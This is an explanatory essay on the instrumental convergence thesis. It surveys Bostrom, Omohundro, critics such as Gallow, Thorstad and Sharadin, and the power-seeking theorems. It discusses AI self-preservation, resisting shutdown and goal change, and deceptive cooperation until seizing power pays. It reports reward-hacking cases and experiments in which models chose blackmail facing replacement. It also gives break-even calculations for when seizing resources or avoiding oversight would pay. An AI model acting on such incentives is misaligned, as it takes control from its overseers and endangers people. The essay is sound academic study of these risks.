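# Does instrumental convergence mean that a superintelligence will inevitably pursue dangerous goals?

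## What the thesis says and how strongly it has been stated

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims may seek some of the same things, because those things help with almost any aim. Survival is the usual example. Others are resources, knowledge, and power, broadly meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

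Both were writing about AI, and Bostrom mainly about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. If such a system would gather resources and resist shutdown whatever task its designers gave it, which is far from certain, then choosing a harmless task would not make it safe. Writers have stated the thesis at quite different strengths, sometimes within a single paper, and part of the disagreement is between people who have different versions of it in mind.

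### Goals and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with the bad argument that people on aeroplanes must enjoy buying tickets, because nobody boards without one. The passengers bought tickets only because they wanted to be in another city, and they would lose interest in tickets if the trip were cancelled.

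A convergent instrumental goal is one that would help achieve a very wide range of final goals. A plane ticket is a small-scale example because it is as useful to a wedding guest as to a smuggler.

Much of the literature pictures an agent as a maximiser of expected utility. Such an agent attaches a number, its utility, to each possible outcome. To rate an act, it weights each of those numbers by the probability that the act leads to that outcome, and adds up the results:

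EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Then it does whatever scores highest. Suppose a robot gives a delivered coffee a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The short corridor runs past an engineer who switches off four passing robots in ten. The long corridor has no engineer, but the robot spills the coffee there one time in ten. The short route scores 0.6 and the long one 0.9, so the robot goes the long way round. Its utility function contains nothing about off switches, and it avoids one anyway. This is the point of a line by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". (Change one number, so that the engineer stops only one robot in twenty, and the short route scores 0.95. Now the robot walks straight past the engineer.)

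Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, argued that an advanced AI should be expected to fit the expected utility model because departures from it waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for every leg and ending up no better off by its own preferences. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would want to remove such faults, including ones nobody had yet exploited. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts expected utility as the standard account of choosing means well, but doubts that optimisation must push every agent towards it. The model is at least neutral about goals, because it does not restrict which outcomes the agent ranks highest.

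### The orthogonality thesis and the paperclip maximiser

That neutrality matters because of a companion claim, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, excluding wisdom and moral insight. So a mind could be superb at planning and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach.

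He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated motives, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be hard in practice. So orthogonality doesn't show which goals a real system is likely to have. It only undermines the reassuring idea that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to want what decent people want.

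The best-known illustration is older than either label. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers give it this goal through a serious design mistake, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine bears humans no malice, but they are in its way and, as Bostrom put it in 2012, "they certainly constitute physical resources".

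The paperclip maker in the 2003 paper would resist any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that began with a friendly goal would keep it just as firmly, since dropping it would make the friendly outcome less likely. Goal preservation would be beneficial in that case. A convergent instrumental goal becomes dangerous when pursuing it would seriously harm people or take control away from them. Whether that happens depends on the agent's final goal, the situation, and how far the agent goes in pursuing the instrumental goal.

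### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's example was a chess robot, which he chose because it sounds innocent. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, as would money for chess books and tutors. Better algorithms would improve its play for the rest of its existence, which makes self-improvement especially attractive. If its owners made it care about checkers too, it would play less chess, which would be a loss by its present standards. Copies of itself could play additional games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sorts these tendencies into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

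Omohundro called them drives, which his 2008 paper defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The claim is very broad, since he expected the drives in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". It is less strong than it is broad, because a tendency only makes some behaviour more likely, and other goals, drawbacks or training may outweigh it. Omohundro thought designers should counteract the drives by building in goals that take account of other people. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that he had seen "no evidence that it's extremely hard" to create goals aligned with human values, though he warned that simple proposals tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. He also set aside "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, to which the drives do not apply.

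Omohundro does not hedge his examples this way. In the 2013 piece, the chess robot "will become a killer" to protect itself, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. This flat prediction is still consistent with the hedged definition, since Omohundro gave the robot one goal and no scruples that would counteract the tendency. The example cannot show how closely a real superintelligence would resemble that robot.

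### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might or might not resist. Nobody would say that a person has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other goals. He preferred to speak of instrumental reasons, and he listed five goals that such reasons would support, attaching limits to nearly all of them.

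Agents have a reason for self-preservation because most goals concern the future, and an agent that still exists can usually do something for its goal later. But software that can copy itself or switch machines may have little reason to preserve any one body, so Bostrom ranks goal preservation, which he calls goal-content integrity, as more fundamental. An agent is more likely to work for its present final goals next year if it still has them, so it has a reason to keep them from being changed. Even here, he describes agents that would alter their own goals for good reason. For example, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise.

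Cognitive enhancement helps an agent make better decisions. But thinking takes time and resources, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to do much of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Not every agent would fix the kind of inconsistency that worried Omohundro either, because if no one is around to exploit it, fixing it may take more resources than leaving it alone would waste.

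Better technology, which Bostrom calls technological perfection, lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs, provided the gain outweighs the effort and resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it.

Bostrom makes his strongest claim about resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, including more computation, backups and defences. A superintelligence without rivals could send out one self-replicating probe whose descendants would settle much of the reachable universe, so even a small benefit from further resources would justify the effort. He writes that an "extremely wide range" of final goals would lead such an agent to acquire resources without limit. He says this may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to expand so easily or are surrounded by others of similar strength.

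### One thesis in several wordings

Bostrom states the thesis more strongly in his abstract than in his formal statement. In the abstract, he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". In the formal statement, he writes that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

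The formal statement is weaker than the first version in two ways. It replaces "will" with "likely", and all the agents in the range with "many", which could be a small fraction, since ten thousand possible minds out of a billion would be many. The sentence leading up to the formal statement uses "almost any intelligent agent" instead of "many". His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, uses "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", as quoted by the legal scholar John Danaher in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

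It seems fairest to judge Bostrom by the version he labelled as the thesis, and to treat the abstract as a condensed form of it. On that reading, the instrumental convergence thesis is that convergent instrumental goals exist and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The inference that agents are likely to pursue these goals because they are useful is a separate argument, and critics have challenged it directly.

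### Four claims that often travel together

Much of the confusion clears up once one separates four things that people mean when they say that a goal, such as gaining power, is convergent:

1. It would be useful for most final goals.
2. Most agents would have some reason to seek it.
3. Most agents would in fact seek it.
4. Every superintelligence would seek it, whatever the cost.

Many people claim only that the goal would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's sentence into Goal Realization (certain things would help agents achieve their goals) and Goal Pursuit (agents would be likely to pursue those things). He notes that several recent authors, including Leonard Dung, and Adam Bales and colleagues, define the thesis as Goal Realization alone. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* defines it the same way. *Questioning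 Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model at successive stages of training, is more cautious and treats even usefulness as conditional.

A stronger version of the thesis says that agents would have some reason to pursue instrumental goals such as power and survival. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI is among the most cited in the field, writes in a passage that Tarsney quotes that agents with problematic objectives "will generally have incentives, other things equal" to gain and keep power. "Other things equal" means that other considerations can outweigh those incentives. Bostrom is similarly careful about survival, which he thinks agents would value instrumentally "to some degree". A note at the foot of the Arbital entry calls this "convergent pressure, not convergent decision". For example, someone who treasures a particular oak tree may have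 reasons to want timber but will not cut the tree down for it, however many other goals the timber would serve.

The founding texts claim roughly that most agents would actually seek the goal. Omohundro makes this claim about his drives, and Bostrom's formal statement amounts to it if "many" is read as "most". Tarsney describes a "default tendency" among agents with most possible final goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues set out to state a claim of this kind mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), and kept the qualifier "tend" in their title. Arbital's rough test takes a very large set of simple utility functions and counts a strategy as convergent if the best available plans for at least 90% of them seem to involve it. The entry states that this describes "a default or a majority of cases, not a universal generalization", and that it does not predict what any laboratory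 will build.

It is much harder to find a source claiming that every capable agent will pursue power and resources whatever the consequences. The campaign site Keep the Future Human makes the universal claim: "Any highly competent goal-oriented agent will want to acquire more power and resources." But that sentence doesn't say agents will pursue them whatever the consequences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states that capable agents converge on the same goals whatever they ultimately want, then presents Bostrom's wording as the precise statement of that result, although his "likely" and "many" make a weaker claim. In the IEET commentary, Danaher makes a similar shift, from things that help in a wide range of environments to a likely sub-goal "of all agents". Such small changes in wording present a tendency as something close to a law.

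The "whatever the cost" part comes mostly from critics. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which argues that intelligent agents need many values rather than one overriding goal, paraphrases the thesis as the expectation that superintelligent agents will "do everything they can" to achieve their instrumental goals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes pessimists in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* who hold that training powerful AI systems "will inevitably lead them to seek power or deceive humans", but he quotes no one saying so. He rejects that position and accepts a milder one, that training can go wrong in many unpredictable ways, some of which could be catastrophic.

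The critics had some basis for this reading. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro said that a system whose goals favour modifying itself "will devote all of its efforts" to getting round any barrier in its way. But he was speaking of "almost every" sufficiently powerful system, and he acknowledged exceptions. Other sympathetic sources do too. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, the weaker of which might destroy itself to leave everything to the stronger.

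The claim that every agent would pursue such a goal whatever the consequences exaggerates both how many agents would pursue it and how far they would go. Thorstad formulates a claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that drops the first exaggeration but keeps much of the second. This is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity, meaning that humanity would lose control over its own future for good. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a claim this strong, and that the argument's defenders have not established it.

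Tarsney reconstructs the argument from a different premise, that agents tend to seek power by default. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone will not remove this tendency. Aligning an agent with chosen values is also hard, so nobody should be extremely confident before releasing a new system that training has removed the tendency. A system with superhuman abilities that values power could do catastrophic harm. The conclusion is that building systems with such abilities is very risky, which can be true even if not every superintelligence would seek power. Those who think catastrophe is almost certain need stronger premises, both about what current training methods put into a system and about what is useful to it.

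## Why being useful is not enough for being pursued

In his formal statement of the thesis, Bostrom treats the usefulness of certain things as "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them. He offers little support for this inference beyond the remark that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. That is probably true, but such an agent should also be better at noticing the drawbacks of pursuing those things.

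The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, rejects the step from being useful to being pursued. He writes that being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take to get and he might well fail. He therefore splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims, one about what would be valuable for a superintelligence to have and one about what would be rational for it to pursue. Any argument that catastrophe is the likely result has to rely on the second claim, because only that one concerns how the system would behave. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what it would take to get, how likely the attempt is to fail, how bad failure would be, and what else the agent could be doing.

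People often blur the difference between being useful and being pursued by saying that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gain resources. The phrase could mean that resources would be valuable to it if it had them, or that going after them would be rational. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends an easy claim when challenged and then goes back to relying on a harder one.

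If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then it is valuable to every agent by definition. But that doesn't show that a superintelligence will pursue it, since free birthday candles are valuable in the same sense and nobody predicts that superintelligences will stockpile them. Several formal papers instead define power as having more options, and on that definition it isn't always valuable. Choosing among many options takes effort, so a rational agent may prefer fewer, and having more options than everybody else can cause resentment.

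Besides limiting his five goals, Bostrom lists reasons in a footnote why a superintelligence with no rivals might still leave some technology undeveloped. Its final goal might rule the technology out, or it might have committed earlier not to build it. It might also avoid technology that could threaten its own future stability, as a world government might avoid inventing things that would help rebels. So the disagreement is mostly about how often such reasons would outweigh usefulness, which can't be determined from the wording of the thesis.

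### When seizing resources pays

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, sets out the necessary comparison, which is between two acts open to an agent that will follow the same rule afterwards whichever it picks. The better act is the one with the higher expected utility, after counting the disadvantages of both and excluding any act that a hard constraint forbids. This shows only that the act is better than that one alternative, and a third act might be better than either.

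Here is a simple case. An agent cares only about finishing one task, and as things stand it will finish with probability 0.95. If it first seized a large amount of extra computing power, the probability would be 0.99. If the seizure failed, its operators would shut it down and the task would never get done. Writing p for the chance that the seizure succeeds, the agent does better by trying only if

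0.99 × p > 0.95, which means p > 0.96 (roughly).

The computers are certainly useful to this agent, since they would cut its risk of failure from 5% to 1%. It should still leave them alone unless it is about 96% sure of getting away with it. More generally, the break-even chance is

p* = (value of carrying on − value after a failed attempt) / (value after success − value after a failed attempt)

as long as success would be better than carrying on. Small changes to the story move this number a long way:

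| Agent | Carries on | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails | Should try if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task; failure means shutdown | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 96% |
| One task; failure is only a setback | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 56% |
| One task; the seizure itself causes delays | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0 | never |
| Paperclips, each worth as much as the last | 1 million | 1 trillion | 0 | one in a million |

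The last row is the kind of agent that people who worry about convergence usually have in mind. It values paperclips linearly, so the trillionth is worth as much to it as the first. It can make a million by staying in its factory or a trillion by taking over the world's industry. Both this agent and the one with the task in the top row would lose everything if they failed. This agent should gamble even at terrible odds because it has so much more to gain, whereas the agent with the task is already close to the best outcome it can imagine.

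Tarsney reaches a related conclusion through a more abstract argument. He finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and may predict rather little about other agents, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants.

Even the paperclip agent shouldn't act on odds of two in a million if it expects much better odds later. Acting now yields two million expected paperclips, against one million from staying in the factory for ever. But if the agent expects its odds to reach one in two within a few years, waiting yields about half a trillion, and in the meantime it will look like a diligent factory manager. Bostrom gives a similar warning about an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people until it expects more digits from destroying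 them, when its behaviour would take "a sinister turn". Good conduct while the odds are poor is therefore weak evidence about what an agent like this would do when they improve.

### Whether intelligence makes the costs disappear

An obvious reply is that becoming a billionaire is hard for a philosopher but might be easy for a superintelligence. Gallow says that people have made this argument to him in conversation. They argue that a superintelligence will be more willing to acquire resources, technology and so on because it will have to give up much less to get them.

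Bostrom's self-replicating probes, which would make resources in space very easy to obtain, fit this reply. Suppose a superintelligence cared only about what happened in one small region, such as the space its home planet occupies. It could still use matter from elsewhere to build defences around the region and computers to work out how to run it better. Each addition would help less than the one before but would also take less effort, so Bostrom thinks the expansion might continue indefinitely.

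Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want. So saying that the costs will be low for a superintelligence assumes something about its desires, and the orthogonality thesis was supposed to be a reason not to make such assumptions by reflection alone. For example, if an agent wanted above all to leave the asteroids undisturbed, mining them would be a very large cost to it, however good its drills were.

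This is correct, but it applies to some drawbacks more than others. Time, energy and the risk of capture are drawbacks for nearly any agent because they get in the way of nearly any project, and greater intelligence plausibly does reduce them. The p in the calculation above depends on the agent's abilities and the strength of whoever is guarding the computers, and has little to do with what the agent wants. If p rises to 0.999, even the agent with the modest task should seize the computers (assuming that it cares about nothing else and that the seizure doesn't slow it down). But an agent may also object to hurting people, and there is no general reason for that objection to weaken as its planning improves. So the billionaire example is much less convincing when applied to a superintelligence, and whatever else the agent values matters most.

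### The bank robbery

Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he knew he would get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises on these values, but he would not abandon them even for a very large gain.

In Thorstad's terms, the example challenges the step from Goal Realization (what would help) to Goal Pursuit (what agents would be likely to do). Goal Realization concerns one goal at a time, but agents usually have several and don't always sacrifice all the others for one.

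Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires agents to go as far as permanently disempowering humanity, so Thorstad considers how far people go in pursuing their goals. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer would take it if doing so greatly harmed others, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. This is partly because they expect to fail, but he thinks most people also find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

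Humans may be a poor guide to AI. Bostrom pictures human minds as a small cluster in a vast space of possible minds, and a machine from elsewhere in that space might have no scruples at all. But Thorstad's argument doesn't require machines to share his scruples. The usefulness of money doesn't settle whether someone robs a bank, and likewise the usefulness of power doesn't settle what a superintelligence does. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will seize power has to add a premise about what it will care about.

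### The argument from misalignment

The usual premise is that the system will be misaligned, meaning that it will have goals people would not want it to have. Thorstad describes an argument with two claims, first that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and second that such agents would be likely to pursue things such as power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

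He objects that "misaligned" is too broad. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody should expect it to overthrow a government. For the argument to work, the deployed systems must be misaligned in a much stronger sense, and he suggests two. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent considers some kinds of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, the agent values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh how bad disempowerment is.

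The paperclip agent can show the difference. Suppose that it now dislikes disempowering humanity, as much as it would dislike losing X paperclips, and that a successful seizure would disempower humanity. It should try if

p × (1 trillion − X) > 1 million.

If X is a thousand, the agent gives human control catastrophically little weight, and the extra term changes almost nothing. If X is a thousand trillion, the bracket is negative and the agent leaves people alone whatever the odds. But suppose the agent then learns to mine the asteroids and could make a million trillion paperclips. X hasn't changed, but it is now only a tenth of one percent of the value of those paperclips, so they far outweigh it. An agent that seems to have enormous respect for humanity could therefore end up putting paperclips first, if the value it places on humanity is fixed and the value it places on paperclips grows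 without limit.

Defenders of the argument say that people could build such a system by accident. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they reward some stand-in for it, and a system can score well on the stand-in without doing what they wanted. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Real cases are less dramatic. One simulated agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head.

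Even with a sensible reward, an agent can learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Defenders add that such goals may be hard to detect, because large AI models are hard to interpret and a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason not to mention it.

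Thorstad accepts that these failures happen and that some will escape notice, but he denies that anyone has shown they will be large enough. Russell's story is plausible for a machine that receives its goal as a bare formula, but language models learn a good deal of moral common sense from their training text. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed reasonable strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. It also rejected hoarding keys, because the game gave points for chests. Thorstad expects misgeneralization to narrow as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations in training, much as it does in people.

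The GPT-4o test is the weakest part of this reply. It shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan and say what was wrong with it. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do partway through a long task, with real tools and a strong reason to cut corners. *The Veto Variable* cites experiments in which several leading models, placed in simulated companies and facing shutdown or replacement, chose blackmail. Presumably those models could also have explained why blackmail is wrong. (The experimenters built the scenarios to create this pressure, so the results don't show how common the behaviour is.)

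There is also some evidence that more training may not keep narrowing the gap. *The Veto Variable* describes a 2023 study in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised systems increasingly hard against a learned stand-in for human judgement. Scores on the stand-in kept rising, but performance on the standard it was meant to capture improved at first and then got worse. This "true" standard was itself a model, and the study did not involve seizing power, but it does show that optimising harder for an imperfect target can increase misalignment.

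A defender can also say that Thorstad asks for too much. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, whereas the corresponding premise in Carlsmith's argument, as Thorstad reproduces it, is only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If the world contains many powerful systems, one whose other goals outweigh its regard for people may be enough, unless the others can stop it. This seems like a fair reply, but the argument then depends mostly on how likely training is to produce at least one such system, rather than on instrumental convergence. The usefulness of power for most goals is very little evidence of how likely this is. Thorstad similarly thinks the argument needs substantive assumptions about how a system is built, how well it can learn values and what its training is like.

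His criticism shows that the known failures fall well short of those the argument depends on. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would care enough about human control, and that optimistic conclusion would need separate evidence.

### What it means to promote a goal

Gallow and Thorstad mostly accept that resources and power would be useful, but question what follows from that. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions an earlier step, the claim that almost any superintelligence would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to open an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. The claim therefore depends on what "promote"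 means, and Sharadin argues that neither of the main philosophical accounts of promotion supports it.

The natural account is that an act promotes a goal if it raises the probability of success above some baseline. One candidate for the baseline is the probability of success if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the post as long as he doesn't pester the department. Doing nothing is clearly the way to promote his goal, but it can't raise his chances above what they would be if he did nothing.

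Another candidate for the baseline is the probability of achieving the goal just before the agent acts. The applicant, now hired, wants tenure. He has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, which would give him a 95% chance of tenure. He has a 10% chance of publishing now and then, which would give him a 75% chance, and a 2% chance of never publishing, which would give him almost no chance. His overall chance of tenure before he acts is therefore about 91%. Publishing now and then would lower it to 75%, so on this account it works against tenure, even though it is far better than never publishing.

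Sharadin's solution is to always state the alternative an action is being compared with. Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Applied to superintelligence, this splits the frightening claim in two. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none does promote almost any goal, but that is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two options. Sharadin points out that guaranteeing every agent a basic income could prevent that choice. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but there are many goals it doesn't promote. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

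He makes the same point with a man named Brett. Cooking and eating people would serve almost any goal Brett might have better than cooking and eating poison would. This gives us little reason to stay away from Brett, because he will rarely have to choose between the two.

On the rival account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. For an agent that wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain counted is an improvement. But owning a thousand planets doesn't itself get any sand counted. It might make a complete count more likely, but that argument relies on probabilities again, so one has to say what alternative it is being compared with.

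Sharadin expects the objection that some goals, like calculating digits of pi, are open-ended, so more resources would always help. He replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligences would have such goals, and that even for those that did, having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because pursuing a fortune is harder than pursuing a modest sum and can go wrong in worse ways.

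The break-even calculation already accounts for much of this, because an expected utility maximiser compares seizing resources with its other options. The agent with one task illustrates Sharadin's point, since it will usually do better with the resources it has. The paperclip agent shows the point's limit. For that agent, pursuing extreme resources rather than moderate ones is worthwhile at anything better than one chance in a million, and the extra difficulty would have to be colossal to change this. Sharadin grants that a superintelligence would be frightening if it had an open-ended goal that extreme resources really did promote. His argument is strong against anyone who infers the danger while claiming to know nothing about a superintelligence's goals, but much weaker against someone with independent grounds for expecting open-ended goals.

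He also leaves aside how strong these instrumental reasons would be, though he suspects they would usually be extremely weak. *The Veto Variable* argues that people's power to override an AI lowers the expected achievement of nearly any goal the AI regards as settled, if the AI sees no benefit in being corrected. By its own standards, such an AI would be better off if people were less likely to use that power. But the paper concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

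The size of the incentive depends partly on how the AI behaves. Suppose a well-behaved system faces one chance in a thousand that its overseers will step in and end its task. Removing that risk would raise its chance of success by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the attempt carried a 1% risk of discovery and shutdown, it would lower the chance of success by about ten times as much as it could raise it. According to the paper, the incentive in a case like this still exists but has almost no force. Hardware faults and rival agents also lower the expected achievement of almost any goal. The paper leaves open how much human oversight adds to these risks for any actual system.

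## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to strengthen the argument that AI would seek power by proving theorems about simplified agents. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an early model of an agent that moves resources between regions of a universe. According to Thorstad's summary in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the agent is willing to drain the regions it is indifferent to. Most later theorems build on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Alexander Turner and four colleagues wrote it partly to answer the common complaint that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them. They asked whether agents with no instincts, only a goal and a perfect ability to plan for it, would still seek power.

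### A robot in a hallway

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of states and actions. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. For each state and action, a fixed rule gives the probability of every possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. A reward function assigns a number to each state, which the agent receives for every time step it spends there.

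A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state it might be in. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total reward (on average, if chance is involved), with later rewards counting for less:

total = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the state the agent starts in, s₁ the state one step later, and so on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how patient the agent is. When γ is near 0, the agent cares about little beyond the next step, and when γ is near 1, it cares mostly about where it ends up.

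Here is a small world to work with. A robot starts in a hallway. It can switch itself off permanently, or it can walk into an anteroom, whose door locks behind it. The anteroom leads to three workbenches, and the robot can stay at any of them for ever. Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for being off, 0.1 for the anteroom, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the benches. (A robot that is off still collects the reward for that state at every step. This is odd if you think of reward as a treat, but less odd if you think of it as a score for how good a situation is.)

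The scores count from the moment the robot leaves the hallway. With γ = 0.5, switching off scores 0.6 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.2 and going to the best bench scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.0, so the robot switches itself off. With γ = 0.9, switching off scores 6 and going to the best bench scores 8.2, so the robot goes to the bench.

Now suppose we don't know the rewards. We treat them as independent and identically distributed, which means that each one is a separate draw from the same distribution, say with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. A sufficiently patient robot ignores the anteroom, where it spends only one step, and goes to whichever of the four lasting states has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the robot goes to the off state one time in four and avoids shutdown the other three.

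Nothing in this robot resembles a fear of death. It avoids shutdown 75% of the time because three of the four places where it could end up are somewhere else. (A very impatient robot would compare only the off state with the anteroom, and would switch itself off half the time.)

### Power as average success

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power a state gives an agent, imagine handing the agent a reward function at random, letting it pursue that function perfectly from there, and averaging the results:

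POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the fraction in front converts it into something like a reward per step.

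In the robot's world, the off state has a power of 1/2. The robot has no choices left there, so its reward is a single random number between 0 and 1, which averages 1/2. From the anteroom, it can pick the best of three such numbers, which averages 3/4. An action seeks more power than another, in this sense, if it leads on average to states with more power, so walking into the anteroom "seeks power" compared with switching off.

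This doesn't make power-seeking optimal by definition. An appendix to the paper gives a counterexample in which the action that leads to more power is the best one only a third of the time. A road with three stopping places, A, B and C, in that order, gives the same numbers. The agent can go to A and then on to B and C, or it can go straight to B, from which it can reach C but not A. Going to A keeps all three places open and gives a power of 3/4, while going straight to B gives 2/3. But A is the best place only a third of the time. The rest of the time, a patient agent does better to go straight to B, because going through A would be a detour.

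### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems don't depend on rewards being random numbers between 0 and 1. For any reward function, the proof covers every way of rearranging its numbers over the states. Suppose the robot's four lasting states have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the states, six put the 10 on the off state and eighteen put it on a bench. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. An action "tends" to be optimal if, for any starting numbers, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

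The main theorem about keeping options open compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. Suppose the larger part contains a copy of the smaller, meaning that after relabelling some states, the agent could do everything in the larger part that it could do in the smaller. Then going to the larger part wins the vote or ties, however patient the agent is. The paper's example has two rooms with two states each. The agent can stay in either state of the right-hand room. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one state and can visit the other only by going back and forth. The right-hand room offers every option the left-hand one does, plus the option of staying in the second state, so going right tends to be optimal.

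The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, exchanging the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right makes going right strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favours left has its own partner that favours right. The reward functions that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right.

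Exact copies are rare in realistic worlds, so the paper has a second group of results for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. These agents are perfectly patient, and only the states they keep returning to matter to them. If there are at least two states where such an agent could stay for ever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Shutdown is usually such a state in these models, and because the agent can't leave it, it has to avoid shutdown to end up anywhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour dodging the ghost, though hardly any resemble the game's real scoring.

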